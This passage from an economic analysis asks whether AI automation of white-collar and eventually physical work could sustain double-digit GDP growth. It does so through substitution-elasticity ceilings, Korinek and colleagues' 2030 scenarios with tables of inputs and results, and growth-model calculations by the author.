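The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. With mobile workers and full adjustment of capital, it is 7 times the no-AI level at σ = 0.5, 26 times at 0.7 and 50 times at 0.75. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling (own calculation). No task is then a weak link, and infinite productivity in even one task makes total output infinite.

Jones and Tonetti cite that last result, which sounds absurd, as a reason to prefer values of σ below 1. But it sounds absurd partly because it assumes infinite productivity. If the output of white-collar tasks rises a hundredfold and nothing else changes, GDP rises to 1.6 times its no-AI level at σ = 0.5 and to an extraordinary but not impossible 5.6 times at σ = 1.

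The value of σ matters more as AI keeps improving. At σ = 1, every doubling of white-collar output adds about 30 percent to GDP. The economy could therefore grow at 10 percent a year for as long as white-collar output grew about 22 percent a year faster than it would have without AI (own calculations). At σ = 0.5, the first doubling adds 23 percent, the second 13 percent and the third 7 percent, so improvements in office work alone could not sustain 10 percent growth, however fast they came.

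So whether double-digit growth could last without robots depends heavily on whether σ is closer to 0.5 or to 1, and the estimates do not rule out values near 1.

### Whether past estimates apply to AI

All estimates of σ come from past changes, none of which resembled an unlimited supply of cognitive work. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti calibrated their model on data from the past several decades, and that some of the parameters they treat as fixed might change as AI advances. Coey's examples are about research, where AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, but the point also applies to σ. A firm that can hire any number of competent digital workers might work around a shortage in ways that no firm could before.

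Coey proposes adding these digital workers to the model as a third input, alongside people and machines. Their number would grow with investment, easing what he calls the main drag on growth, the slow growth of human labor. This would help a great deal with tasks that digital workers can do. But in Jones and Tonetti's framework, software that takes over a task already counts as capital, and firms can already buy more of it. More digital workers still couldn't do tasks such as installing a boiler, so the change would speed up automation without changing how the remaining tasks limit growth.

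Another of Coey's suggestions is a more serious problem for the model. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a person or a machine performs each task, so better machines never make people more productive at the tasks they still do. In practice, people often work with AI on the same task. An electrician with an AI assistant may find a fault in half the time. The model can allow for this if finding the fault and repairing it are treated as separate tasks, and AI has taken over only the first. But then occupations are a poor guide to which work is left. If AI did a tenth of the work outside white-collar occupations, the remaining share would fall from 0.376 to 0.338, and the ceilings with full adjustment would rise from 4.0 to 4.7 times and from 7.1 to 8.7 times (own calculation).

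Doubts about past estimates also weaken the optimistic case. Barnett's article included a scenario with a σ of 10, based on the shift to remote work during the pandemic. In that scenario, output would rise about 300 times if the remote workforce grew a thousandfold. With a σ of 0.5, he estimated that output would rise between 1.5 and 3 times, depending on how many workers moved to other tasks. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* objects that the jobs that went remote in 2020 were the ones best suited to it, so the shift is weak evidence about surgeons, cleaners or firefighters. Government stimulus also held up output at the time, which made the substitution look easier than it was.

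The post adds a theoretical argument using a model economy with an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm, both of which need some remote and some on-site work. Consumers switch easily between the two firms' products, but neither firm can easily replace on-site work with remote work. At first, consumers respond to cheap remote work by buying more accounting, and the measured σ is close to 10. As remote work becomes more plentiful, on-site work takes up a growing share of both firms' budgets, and σ falls below 1. In one version, output levels off at about 2.3 times its starting level, even though σ starts above 10.

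Output still rises about fiftyfold in another version of the example, where firms are equally rigid but the mix of work is different. The example therefore shows that a bottleneck could emerge even if σ is high today, but not how much it would limit output. It also suggests that estimates of σ from small changes are least reliable when they are high, since easy substitutions tend to come first.

The elasticity between labor and AI can also depend on how widely firms use AI. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fixed cost of training an AI model for a task. AI may be too expensive for a small firm that performs the task a few hundred times a year, yet cheap for a large firm that performs it millions of times. In the paper's model, the elasticity results from such costs, so it can change as they fall. This elasticity is different from σ, but the fact that it can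 change is another reason not to assume that a value measured today will stay the same.

### Redesigning work around bottlenecks

Optimists also argue that firms will try to get around bottlenecks, because whoever finds a way to do without a task that holds back everything else can make a great deal of money. Coey points out that Jones and Tonetti leave this incentive out of their simulations of future growth. In those simulations, new ideas come from a single common stock that raises productivity across all tasks, and nobody can direct research at the slowest tasks.

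The best evidence for this argument comes from energy. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) find that US firms could hardly replace energy with capital or labor in the short run. But when oil prices jumped in the 1970s, energy-saving innovation increased sharply, and over longer periods the economy substituted away from energy far more easily than it could in the short run. In the model of a companion paper, *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), the share of costs that goes to a scarce resource stays fairly stable in the long run. Economists would expect a stable share despite large price changes if σ were close to 1.

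Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, reach a related conclusion in theory. AI needs data to learn a task, and some tasks generate much less data than others. In their model, when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, market forces direct capital disproportionately to the bottleneck tasks, those with little data, without any central planning.

Redesign may also explain why early gains from AI look small. According to *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, people learn from one task how to do the next. An analyst who builds the spreadsheet understands the numbers better when presenting them to a client. Automating the first few tasks in a linked group adds little, because it can still be worth having workers do them by hand. Automating the rest adds more, since firms can then hand the whole process to AI. If so, a forecast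 based on the first few percent of automated work would underestimate later gains.

Jones and Tonetti allow for one form of redesign, a new procedure for an old task. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. In the model, each new method raises productivity at the same task, tilling. This kind of redesign has therefore gone on throughout the period their data cover, while growth has stayed at about 2 percent a year. The optimists' case requires redesign to happen faster than before, or to reach tasks it has not yet changed.

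Computing is the closest precedent, and it is not encouraging for those who expect double-digit growth. Since 2000, firms have had good reason to reorganize their work around cheap computers, and many have, yet the share of income going to computers has fallen by almost a third. Energy-saving innovation transformed cars and factories within a quarter of a century, but computing power did not become a good substitute for everything else in the same length of time. AI systems that do research might look for ways around their own bottlenecks, which computers could not do.

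The disagreement is about how quickly the number of weak links will fall. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as calming an elderly patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post critical of their model, accepts that dementia care may resist automation but doubts that such tasks would hold back an industrial expansion. It argues that fairly ordinary hardware engineering is now the main constraint on robots, and that the weak links left after 2030 will mostly be inputs like energy rather than human labor.

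On that view, the 37.6 percent of labor tasks outside the office could shrink. If robots took over enough work to leave only 5 percent of the economy's tasks, measured by cost, unautomated, Jones and Tonetti's formula would give a ceiling of 3.6 times the no-AI level at σ = 0.3 and 20 times at σ = 0.5, even before any workers moved or capital grew (own calculation). But this outcome depends on robots, and automating office work would contribute to it only by helping engineers build them.

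Values of σ between 0.3 and 0.5 seem reasonable for a forecast to 2030, because firms will have had little time to redesign their work. A forecaster looking 20 years ahead should also try values closer to 1, since the record on energy suggests that substitution gets easier with time.

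## A worked case: half of white-collar work done by AI in 2030

A forecast that AI will "do half of white-collar work" can mean that AI will be able to do half of it or that firms will use AI to do half of it. Korinek and colleagues modeled both cases for the United States. In their substantial scenario, AI can do about half of white-collar work by January 2030 but does only a fifth, and GDP grows by 5.4 percent over the preceding year. In their extreme scenario, AI does about half, and GDP grows by 15.4 percent. In a third, modest scenario, GDP grows by 2.4 percent. They present the scenarios as illustrations and don't assign probabilities to them.

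### How the model works

The model divides workers into white-collar occupations and all others, and AI affects only white-collar tasks. The CES equation from the previous section combines all tasks into output, with σ = 0.5.

Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI can affect, how often firms use it for them, and how much it saves each time. The first two follow S-curves that start from the mid-2026 values given earlier, and the third follows a straight line. Each scenario also specifies the share of AI use that automates tasks instead of augmenting workers. This share has no direct effect on TFP, but it determines who earns the income and how much capital the economy needs. When software takes over a contract review, everything the firm used to pay a person for it goes to the owners of capital, even if the software is only slightly cheaper. When AI speeds up the lawyer instead, the lawyer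 keeps the task, and at σ = 0.5 about half of the time saved goes into reviewing more contracts while the rest frees labor for other work.

Automated tasks need computers, buildings and power, and in the model these get more expensive as demand for them rises. On the no-AI path, capital earns 6.5 percent a year after depreciation. The model assumes that the capital stock rises 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in its rental price. This is half the long-run response in a study by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, but larger than five years of saving at historical rates would produce. The paper's justification is that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which firms can build in a year or two and finance from anywhere in the world.

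The last part of the model is the search for new jobs. As AI spreads, employers need fewer white-collar workers at the going wage. The wage closes only half of the gap to its market-clearing level in a year, so firms lay off some workers and stop replacing those who quit. Employers in other occupations want more staff but advertise for only part of their shortage each month. In normal times, an unemployed worker's search effort outside their old group of occupations counts for 17 percent as much as effort within it. The paper lowers this to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one. One reason is that only 10 percent of unemployed managers and professionals who find work take a job outside white-collar occupations, compared with 28 percent of sales and office workers.

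### Inputs and results for 2030

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | | |
| Share of all tasks AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| AI's share of all work | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| AI's share of white-collar work* | – | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Gain per task, in logarithms | – | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
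| Share of AI use that automates | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | | |
| GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP, relative to no-AI path | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Capital stock, relative to no-AI path | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labor share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
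| Average wage, relative to no-AI path | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| White-collar wage | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, white-collar workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

*Source: Korinek and colleagues. Row marked with an asterisk: own calculation.*

The results describe January 2030, so the growth rates cover the twelve months of 2029. The paper measures growth as a change in logarithms, so its 15.4 percent corresponds to a 16.6 percent rise in GDP from January 2029 to January 2030 (own calculation). At lower rates the two measures are nearly the same. The growth rates calculated in the rest of this section use the paper's measure.

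In the extreme scenario in *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026), GDP reaches $44.4 trillion in 2030, compared with $33.6 trillion without AI. Almost none of the difference goes to workers. Labor's share of GDP falls to 45 percent, but GDP is 32 percent larger, so total labor income equals about 60 percent of GDP without AI (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), which is roughly what workers would have earned anyway. Capital owners' income is 81 percent higher than it would have been without AI.

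Although that total is unchanged, white-collar workers' combined pay is 31 percent lower than it would be without AI, because there are 21.5 percent fewer white-collar jobs and each pays less. Workers in other occupations gain nearly as much as white-collar workers lose. *程序员转行电工？* (葛 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that white-collar workers fall from 62.2 to 48.7 percent of the workforce. Of the 13.5 percent of the workforce that leaves white-collar jobs, 5.2 points have found other work by 2030 and 8.3 points have not.

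Restoring white-collar incomes would, by the paper's estimate, take transfers worth about 9 percent of GDP, about as much as the country spends on Social Security and Medicare together. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) considers the paper's view of the adjustment too pessimistic. He argues that the workforce can shift from jobs like accounting to jobs like nursing without accountants retraining, as older accountants retire and young people choose nursing instead. He concedes that such changes do little by 2030 but expects them to matter over ten years.

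The model's assumptions about wages and capital are two of its less certain ones. If white-collar wages fell as fast as the market required, they would end up 42 percent below the no-AI path and few white-collar workers would be unemployed, but the GDP gain would rise only from 32 to 37 percent. The supply of capital matters more. If the capital stock rises by only 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in its rental price, the GDP gain is 21 percent and the average wage is 9 percent below the no-AI path. If any amount of capital is available at the old price, the GDP gain is 43 percent and the average wage is 30 percent above that path.

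### Where the 15.4 percent comes from

To a first approximation, the paper's equations split the gain in output per worker into four parts. Let *D* be AI's share of all work, *a* the gain per task, *ψ* the share of AI use that automates, *ρ* the number of new tasks per automated task, and *R* the logarithmic rise in the rental price of capital:

output gain ≈ D × a + (1 − ρ) × ψ × D − (1 − σ) × ψ × D × a − σ × (0.4/0.6) × R

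In the extreme scenario, once displaced workers have found new jobs, *R* is about 0.17, and the four parts are:

0.24 + 0.27 − 0.11 − 0.06 = 0.34 (own calculation)

The first part is the cost saving. The second is slightly larger and comes from capital doing work that people used to do while those people produce something else. The third is negative because σ is below 1, so the economy puts less capital into tasks that have become cheap. The fourth reflects the higher price of capital.

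A log gain of 0.34 is about 41 percent, and the exact equations give 43 percent. The table's figure of 32.4 percent is lower because the model also includes losses from job search. In January 2030, almost 12 percent of workers are unemployed while expanding occupations are still short of staff.

Much of the gain depends on AI replacing workers. Suppose AI did just as much work, but only half of its use were automation and one new task appeared for every two automated. With everyone back at work, GDP would be 24 percent above the no-AI path instead of 43 percent (own calculation).

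This accounts for the level of GDP in January 2030, but growth depends on how quickly the economy reaches it. On the extreme scenario's S-curves, AI's share of all work rises from 2.6 percent in January 2027 to 7.5 percent in January 2028, 17 percent in January 2029 and 30 percent in January 2030. During 2029, AI takes over another fifth of all white-collar work, and GDP rises from about 16 to 32 percent above the no-AI path. This adds 13.4 percentage points to the usual 2 percent growth. If the same step took two years, growth would average 8.7 percent, and if it took three, 6.5 percent, both below double digits (own calculations).

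AI also becomes more capable during 2029, so the table below separates the effect of its wider use from the effect of its improvement. Growth starts at 19 percent instead of 15.4 percent because the table uses the exact equations and leaves out the cost of job search.

| What changes during 2029 | GDP growth |
|---|---|
| Everything, as in the extreme scenario | 19% |
| AI can affect more tasks and saves more on each, but firms still use it for 42% of them | 7% |
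| AI only saves more on the work it already does | 3% |

*Own calculation from the paper's equations.*

Nearly all the growth comes from handing new work to AI. Improvement on work AI already does adds less than one percentage point.

The scenario therefore requires firms to raise their use of AI from 42 to 60 percent of suitable work in one year, while the range of suitable work grows by more than a fifth. By comparison, the share of US firms reporting any use of AI, however small, rose by about 7 percentage points in the eleven months to October 2026. Adoption could be faster once AI systems can take over whole jobs without much setup, but the scenario simply assumes that it will be.

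In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) put fast, economy-wide automation first among the assumptions that forecasts of double-digit growth need. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Moll also co-wrote the study of capital supply behind the model. The two have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. Under the extreme scenario, they would lose the bet in 2029.

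Korinek told Brown that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities and use are growing. At the start of 2027, the three scenarios differ too little to tell apart in surveys, with AI doing 1.6, 2.0 or 2.6 percent of all work. By January 2028, the shares are 2.2, 3.9 and 7.5 percent (own calculation). If AI is doing less than 4 percent of all work then, it is well behind the extreme scenario.

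### Extending the extreme scenario past 2030

The paper stops at 2030, but its exact solution can show how much growth would be left. Suppose AI eventually does all white-collar work, the gain per task stays at 0.8, and unemployment returns to normal. AI still automates 90 percent of the tasks it performs and augments workers on the rest. With σ = 0.5 and no new tasks, the solution reduces to four equations:

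n = −ln(1 − D × [1 − (1 − ψ) × e^(−a/2)])

s = 1 − [0.4 + 0.6 × ψ × D × e^(−a/2)] × e^(R/2)

ln G = 2n + ln(s/0.6)

3R = ln((1 − s)/0.4) + ln G − R

Here *n* is the logarithmic rise in employment outside white-collar occupations, *s* is the labor share, and *G* is GDP as a multiple of the no-AI path. The last equation sets the supply of capital equal to demand. With *D* = 0.624, *ψ* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.8, *n* is 0.873. The other three equations hold when *R* is 0.372, which gives a labor share of 0.246 and:

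ln G = 1.745 − 0.891 = 0.854, so G = 2.35 (own calculation)

GDP ends at 2.35 times its level on the no-AI path, up from 1.32 times in January 2030. An economy growing at 10 percent a year gains about 7.8 percent a year relative to that path, so the remaining rise could support 7.6 more years of 10 percent growth. About one of those years comes from displaced workers finding jobs. The final level is well below the previous section's ceiling of 5.7 times, which assumed the same response of capital, because AI here cuts the cost of white-collar work by 55 percent instead of making it free.

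Growth would probably not be spread so evenly. If AI's spread stays on the extreme scenario's S-curves, the boom is faster and shorter.

| Year | AI's share of white-collar work at year's end | GDP at year's end, as a multiple of the no-AI path | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% | 1.08 | 7% |
| 2028 | 27% | 1.20 | 13% |
| 2029 | 48% | 1.43 | 19% |
| 2030 | 68% | 1.71 | 20% |
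| 2031 | 82% | 1.96 | 16% |
| 2032 | 91% | 2.14 | 11% |
| 2033 | 96% | 2.24 | 7% |
| 2034 | 98% | 2.30 | 4% |

*Own calculation from the paper's equations, without the cost of job search. The gain per task follows the scenario until January 2030 and then stays at 0.8.*

Growth is in double digits for five years and falls to 4 percent by 2034. Displaced workers would take time to find new jobs, which would lower the peak and move some growth to later years. Most economists would consider this scenario wildly optimistic, but it would produce a decade of double-digit growth only if adoption slowed at the right rate to spread the growth out.

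Growth never reaches double digits in the substantial scenario. Even if AI goes on to do all white-collar work with that scenario's gain of 0.45, growth peaks at about 8 percent in 2032, and GDP ends at 1.65 times the no-AI path (own calculation).

Better AI would extend the boom. In the extreme scenario, the gain per task rises by 0.1 a year. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 1.6 in 2038, which is also the value Anthropic researchers estimated from conversations with Claude. GDP would then be 3.2 times the no-AI path, enough for almost 12 years of 10 percent growth after January 2030. But if AI already did all white-collar work, improvement alone would give average growth of about 6 percent as the gain rose from 0.8 to 1.6. Plentiful capital would help about as much as better AI. If the gain stayed at 0.8 and capital were available at its old price, GDP would end at 3.6 times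 the no-AI path (own calculations).

At the end of this extension, around 90 percent of workers would be in non-office occupations, up from 38 percent. The labor share would be 25 percent, and the average wage would be 4 percent below the no-AI path even though the economy would be much larger. Wages depend strongly on how good AI becomes. With a gain of 1.6, they would be 71 percent above that path (own calculations). Tabarrok ran the paper's code over ten years and found that workers as a group would need compensation only in the modest scenario. Workers probably fare better in his extreme case than in this extension because the gain per task keeps rising in the paper's formula.

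### What the model leaves out

Of the factors the model omits, robots would raise growth the most. The model lets AI take over office tasks but not physical ones, which is the main reason the paper gives for stopping at 2030. If AI-controlled machines also took over a quarter of the work outside white-collar occupations, on the same terms, GDP would end at 2.8 times the no-AI path instead of 2.35, which adds about two years of 10 percent growth (own calculation). Robots could extend the boom by more if they arrived after office automation was mostly complete, when growth would otherwise be slowing.

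The model also has no feedback from research to automation. AI makes the economy richer, a richer economy spends more on research, and the resulting ideas make workers more productive, but they do not improve AI or help it take over more tasks. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent above its no-AI path, a figure the paper calls a likely lower bound. Several economists who read a draft thought the paper might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress, according to *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's web page accompanying the paper.

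Adding this feedback would raise growth, though perhaps by less before 2030 than it seems. According to the page, the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves, so its fast rise in the gain per task already includes some of the effect. The omission matters more after 2030, when the extension holds the gain fixed. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, finds that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up that change but might not be enough to cause it.

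The model also leaves out improvements in tasks that machines already did before 2024, such as running a factory line or processing payments. This omission is smaller but works in the same direction, because better machines for those tasks would add to output and support the labor share.

Falling demand would reduce growth. The model calculates what the economy could produce and assumes that somebody buys it, as Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out. If laid-off white-collar workers cut their spending, restaurants and builders might lay people off too, just when the projected growth depends on their hiring. This would matter little in the modest scenario but could remove much of the growth in the extreme one, where unemployment is 12 percent. The model also leaves out the extra demand from building data centers, which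 would raise growth while construction lasted.

The model probably overstates output because it assumes that displaced workers are fully productive in their new jobs from the first day. A software engineer who becomes an electrician, for example, immediately works as well as any other electrician and earns the full wage. People who change occupation often lose 10 to 20 percent of their pay, because some of what they knew is no longer useful. The assumption matters far more in the extension than in the 2030 results, because the extension moves more than half of all workers into new kinds of jobs. Retirement and new entrants would ease the problem over a decade or two, as Tabarrok argues, but could not solve it within the five years that the boom in the table lasts.

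Opposition to data centers, a pause in AI development or a financial crisis would also slow growth, and the model includes none of them. Some of the paper's reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data.

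## Testing whether faster growth lasts

In the extension of the extreme scenario, growth fell back to 4 percent by 2034 because AI had already taken over nearly all office work and had few new tasks to take over. Growth stays high only if the change that caused it continues, and the pace required depends on σ and on how much work people still do.

### When automation stops at a fixed set of tasks

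Suppose AI takes over some group of tasks and then spreads no further. If the total gain multiplies GDP by *G* relative to the no-AI path, it can support growth at a rate *g* for:

years = ln G ÷ ln((1 + g)/1.02)

For 10 percent growth, the divisor is 0.0755, which is how the white-collar ceilings calculated earlier came to last between 3 and 26 years.

Most published gains are near the short end. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an illustration from the final version of Jones's essay, in which GDP rises by 19 percent when AI replaces all cognitive labor, worth half of the economy's inputs. Jones and Tonetti's formula for unlimited automation gives the same gain at a σ of 0.2 (own calculation). In their January 2026 slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, they note that their own 50 percent gain at a σ of 0.5 could raise growth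 by about 5 percentage points a year if it came within a decade, but they call this "still only one-time level effect". With compounding, the increase is closer to 4 points, which would put growth at about 6 percent.

| One-time gain | Years at 5% growth | Years at 10% | Years at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 times (Jones's essay) | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 times (January slides) | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| 2.35 times (extended extreme scenario) | 29 | 11 | 5 |
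| 4 times (ceiling, σ = 0.3) | 48 | 19 | 9 |
| 7 times (ceiling, σ = 0.5) | 67 | 26 | 12 |

*Own calculation. Both ceilings assume that workers move and capital adjusts fully.*

Optimists also cite level effects as a reason to expect fast growth. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists three drivers that could speed up growth about tenfold. One is automating many tasks in a short time, which would raise growth only until the tasks run out. The other two, a rapidly growing AI workforce and the increasing returns it could bring, might last longer.

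Growth after the boom might not even return to 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened to American businesses if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at the tasks they already did. TFP growth from 1950 to 2023 would have averaged about 0.2 percent a year instead of 1.2 percent, a loss of 87 percent. Because σ is below 1, improvements to machines on a fixed set of tasks add less and less to growth. By 2023, capital would have earned almost none of the business sector's income, instead of the 42 percent it actually earned.

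This loss is 57 percent when σ is 0.1. When σ is 0.5, it exceeds 100 percent, meaning that TFP would have fallen. But in all these versions, most of the growth on the no-AI path comes from machines taking over new tasks. A forecast in which office automation ends and growth settles at 2 percent therefore assumes that automation continues elsewhere at its usual pace.

### When machines keep taking over new tasks

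*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) shows how automation can produce steady growth even when every task is essential. In one example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so the automated share approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. GDP growth settles at a constant rate. Workers still earn about two thirds of all income, even as their share of tasks shrinks toward zero, because those tasks are essential and become expensive relative to the goods that machines make.

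If *x* is the fraction of remaining human tasks automated each year, and the capital share is steady, then:

growth of output per worker = rate at which people improve + x ÷ (1 − σ)

Jones and Tonetti's version adds a term, set to zero here, for other sources of TFP growth, such as better products. When σ = 0, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions. As people leave automated tasks, the number of workers on each remaining task grows by *x* a year, and output can grow at the same rate if machines' output grows at least as fast. With a higher σ, the economy can also make more use of whatever machines produce cheaply, so the same *x* gives faster growth.

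Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5 percent a year at the tasks they do. With σ at 0.3, 10 percent growth in output per worker requires:

x = (10 − 0.5) × 0.7 = 6.65 percent a year (own calculation)

The usual growth of the labor force would reduce this only slightly, to about 6.4 percent.

For comparison, Jones and Tonetti estimate that *x* averaged 1.7 percent in American business from 1950 to 2023. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks that people could in principle do, then to estimate how far each was automated in each decade. The automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. In each of these three periods, an average of between 1.6 and 1.9 percent of the remaining tasks were automated each year (own calculation), with no sign of a jump when computers spread. The rate was only 4.2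 percent even in the computer industry, the fastest of the sectors they studied.

The authors call this measurement "heroic", which seems fair. Every task counts equally, the answers come from a language model, and they have not yet repeated the exercise to see how much the answers vary. The required rate also depends on σ:

| σ | Growth per worker if *x* stays at 1.7% | *x* needed for 10% growth |
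|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 0.3 | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| 0.7 | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.8 | 9.0% | 1.9% |

*Own calculation, with people improving by 0.5 percent a year.*

The formula behind the bottom row must also fit past growth, so a high σ does not by itself make double-digit growth easy. At a σ of 0.8, automating 1.7 percent of tasks a year would have added 8.5 points to annual growth since 1950. Actual growth was about 2 percent, so something else would have had to subtract more than 6 points every year. If σ is that high, the true rate of automation must have been far below 1.7 percent.

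We can estimate the combination *x*/(1 − σ) best from the historical record. It is about 2.4 percent with Jones and Tonetti's numbers, and double-digit growth requires about 9.5 percent. So as long as σ stays constant, whatever its value, automation has to run at about four times its past pace. This comparison is more reliable than either number alone.

Machines would also have to improve much faster than they have so far. In steady growth with a labor share of 60 percent, 10 percent growth per worker requires TFP growth of 6 percent. People's own improvement contributes 0.5 points of that, and machines have to contribute the other 5.5. Because machines do 40 percent of the work by value, they must improve about 14 percentage points a year faster than people (own calculation). Jones and Tonetti estimate that this difference has been 3.6 points for American business since 1950 and 9.5 points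 for the computer industry. Both estimates are lower bounds, but they are well below 14 points.

If machines improve more slowly than that while automation advances quickly, the economy spreads its capital more thinly across a growing number of tasks. The capital share then rises, and output grows more slowly than the formula predicts. At a σ of 0.3, a fall in the labor share from 60 to 30 percent over 20 years would lower annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points (own calculation). Aghion and colleagues note that if automation is fast enough relative to investment, the capital share rises to one. Growth then no longer depends on labor, a case discussed below.

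### How soon office work runs out

AI could supply the required automation from office work alone for a while. White-collar work makes up 62.4 percent of human tasks, and at 6.65 percent a year, automation would use all of it up in:

ln(1 ÷ 0.376) ÷ 0.0665 ≈ 15 years (own calculation)

Each year, AI would have to take over a larger share of the remaining office tasks, because all the automation would have to come from a shrinking set of tasks. That share would rise from about 10 percent in the first year to 24 percent in the eleventh, when the tasks still left would presumably be the hardest.

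Fifteen years is long enough to pass the ten-year test but not the stricter one. That result also depends on AI being able to do all white-collar work. If AI could do only remote work, which Barnett puts at 34 percent of tasks, suitable work would run out after six years. A σ of 0.5 would lengthen these periods to 21 and 9 years (own calculations).

The 15 years is shorter than the 19 years in the first table, although both use a σ of 0.3 and full adjustment. They differ because the table assumes 2 percent growth on the no-AI path, and the 1950 calculation suggests that much of that growth comes from automating other work. Here automation outside the office stops, so AI also has to make up for the lost growth.

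Physical automation would have to start long before office tasks ran out, because factories would need years to build enough robots. For fast growth to continue without interruption, robots would have to be taking over tasks at the full 6.65 percent a year by the time no office tasks were left to automate. Under the narrower definition of remote work, that point would come in the early 2030s if the boom began now.

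Fast automation can also use up the tasks left to automate. In the extreme scenario, AI automates roughly 15 percent of the remaining human tasks during 2029 alone (own calculation), more than twice the rate that lasting 10 percent growth requires. This is why growth peaks higher in that scenario and the boom is shorter.

### When no task is a weak link

A single, permanent increase in automation can raise growth for good if σ equals 1. The idea goes back to Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, which studied inventions that save labor but require more capital. Aghion and colleagues give a simplified version, in which:

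growth of output per worker = TFP growth ÷ labor share

This applies the earlier conversion from TFP to GDP to growth rates. Investment adds more to each gain in TFP when capital's share of income is larger. With TFP growth of 1.0 percent and a labor share of 0.6, output per worker grows at 1.7 percent, as it does on the no-AI path. If machines took over all white-collar work, the labor share would fall to 0.6 × 0.376, or about 0.23, and growth in output per worker would rise to 4.4 percent (own calculation).

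This is a large, true growth effect, but it is still less than half of 10 percent. Reaching 10 percent would require TFP growth to rise to 2.3 percent, in addition to the full automation of office work. Alternatively, machines could take over five sixths of the work people do now, which would cut the labor share to 10 percent (own calculations). Faster TFP growth seems easier, since AI would already do more than a third of the economy's work and would only have to improve at it by a few percent more each year.

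However, growth would take decades to reach the new rate. Suppose AI costs as much as the workers it replaces, so output does not jump at the start. If firms keep investing the same share of GDP and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, GDP growth first rises to 2.6 percent and reaches only 3.2 percent after 20 years, compared with a long-run rate of 4.8 percent, including labor force growth (own calculation). If AI costs less than the workers, the savings would also raise GDP once, without changing its long-run growth rate.

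Aghion and colleagues object to this model mainly because it predicts that growth and the capital share should both rise as automation spreads, but both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks done by people in American business has fallen from 67 to 19 percent since 1950. With a σ of 1, that fall should have made growth several times faster.

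One explanation, which Aghion and colleagues credit to Acemoglu and Restrepo, is that new tasks for people appeared as fast as machines took over old ones. In that case σ could still be 1, and AI would raise growth only to the extent that it automated work faster than new work appeared. The other is that σ is below 1, so automated goods took up a smaller share of spending as they got cheaper, even as automation spread. The evidence on computers' falling share of income favors the second. The 4.4 percent figure is therefore best treated as optimistic for office automation without faster technical progress.

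### When machines can do everything

If machines can perform every task, labor no longer limits production. Output is then proportional to capital, which economists write as Y = A × K, where *A* is the output each unit of capital produces in a year. If the economy invests a fraction *s* of its output and a fraction *δ* of its capital wears out each year, growth is:

g = growth of A + s × A − δ

Full automation would not bring double-digit growth by itself. Jones and Tonetti use an investment rate of 20 percent, depreciation of 5 percent and a capital stock worth 2.5 years of output, so *A*, the output per unit of capital, is 0.4. If *A* stayed at 0.4, growth would be 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent. To reach 10 percent, each unit of capital would have to produce almost twice as much, or the economy would have to invest far more, which the next section discusses.

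But growth would probably keep rising, because machines improve. If *A* grew by 4.1 percent a year, roughly the past rate of improvement that Jones and Tonetti estimate, growth would start at about 7 percent and pass 10 percent in the eighth year (own calculation). Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any given time. Their model can produce a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time, if machines also take over all research.

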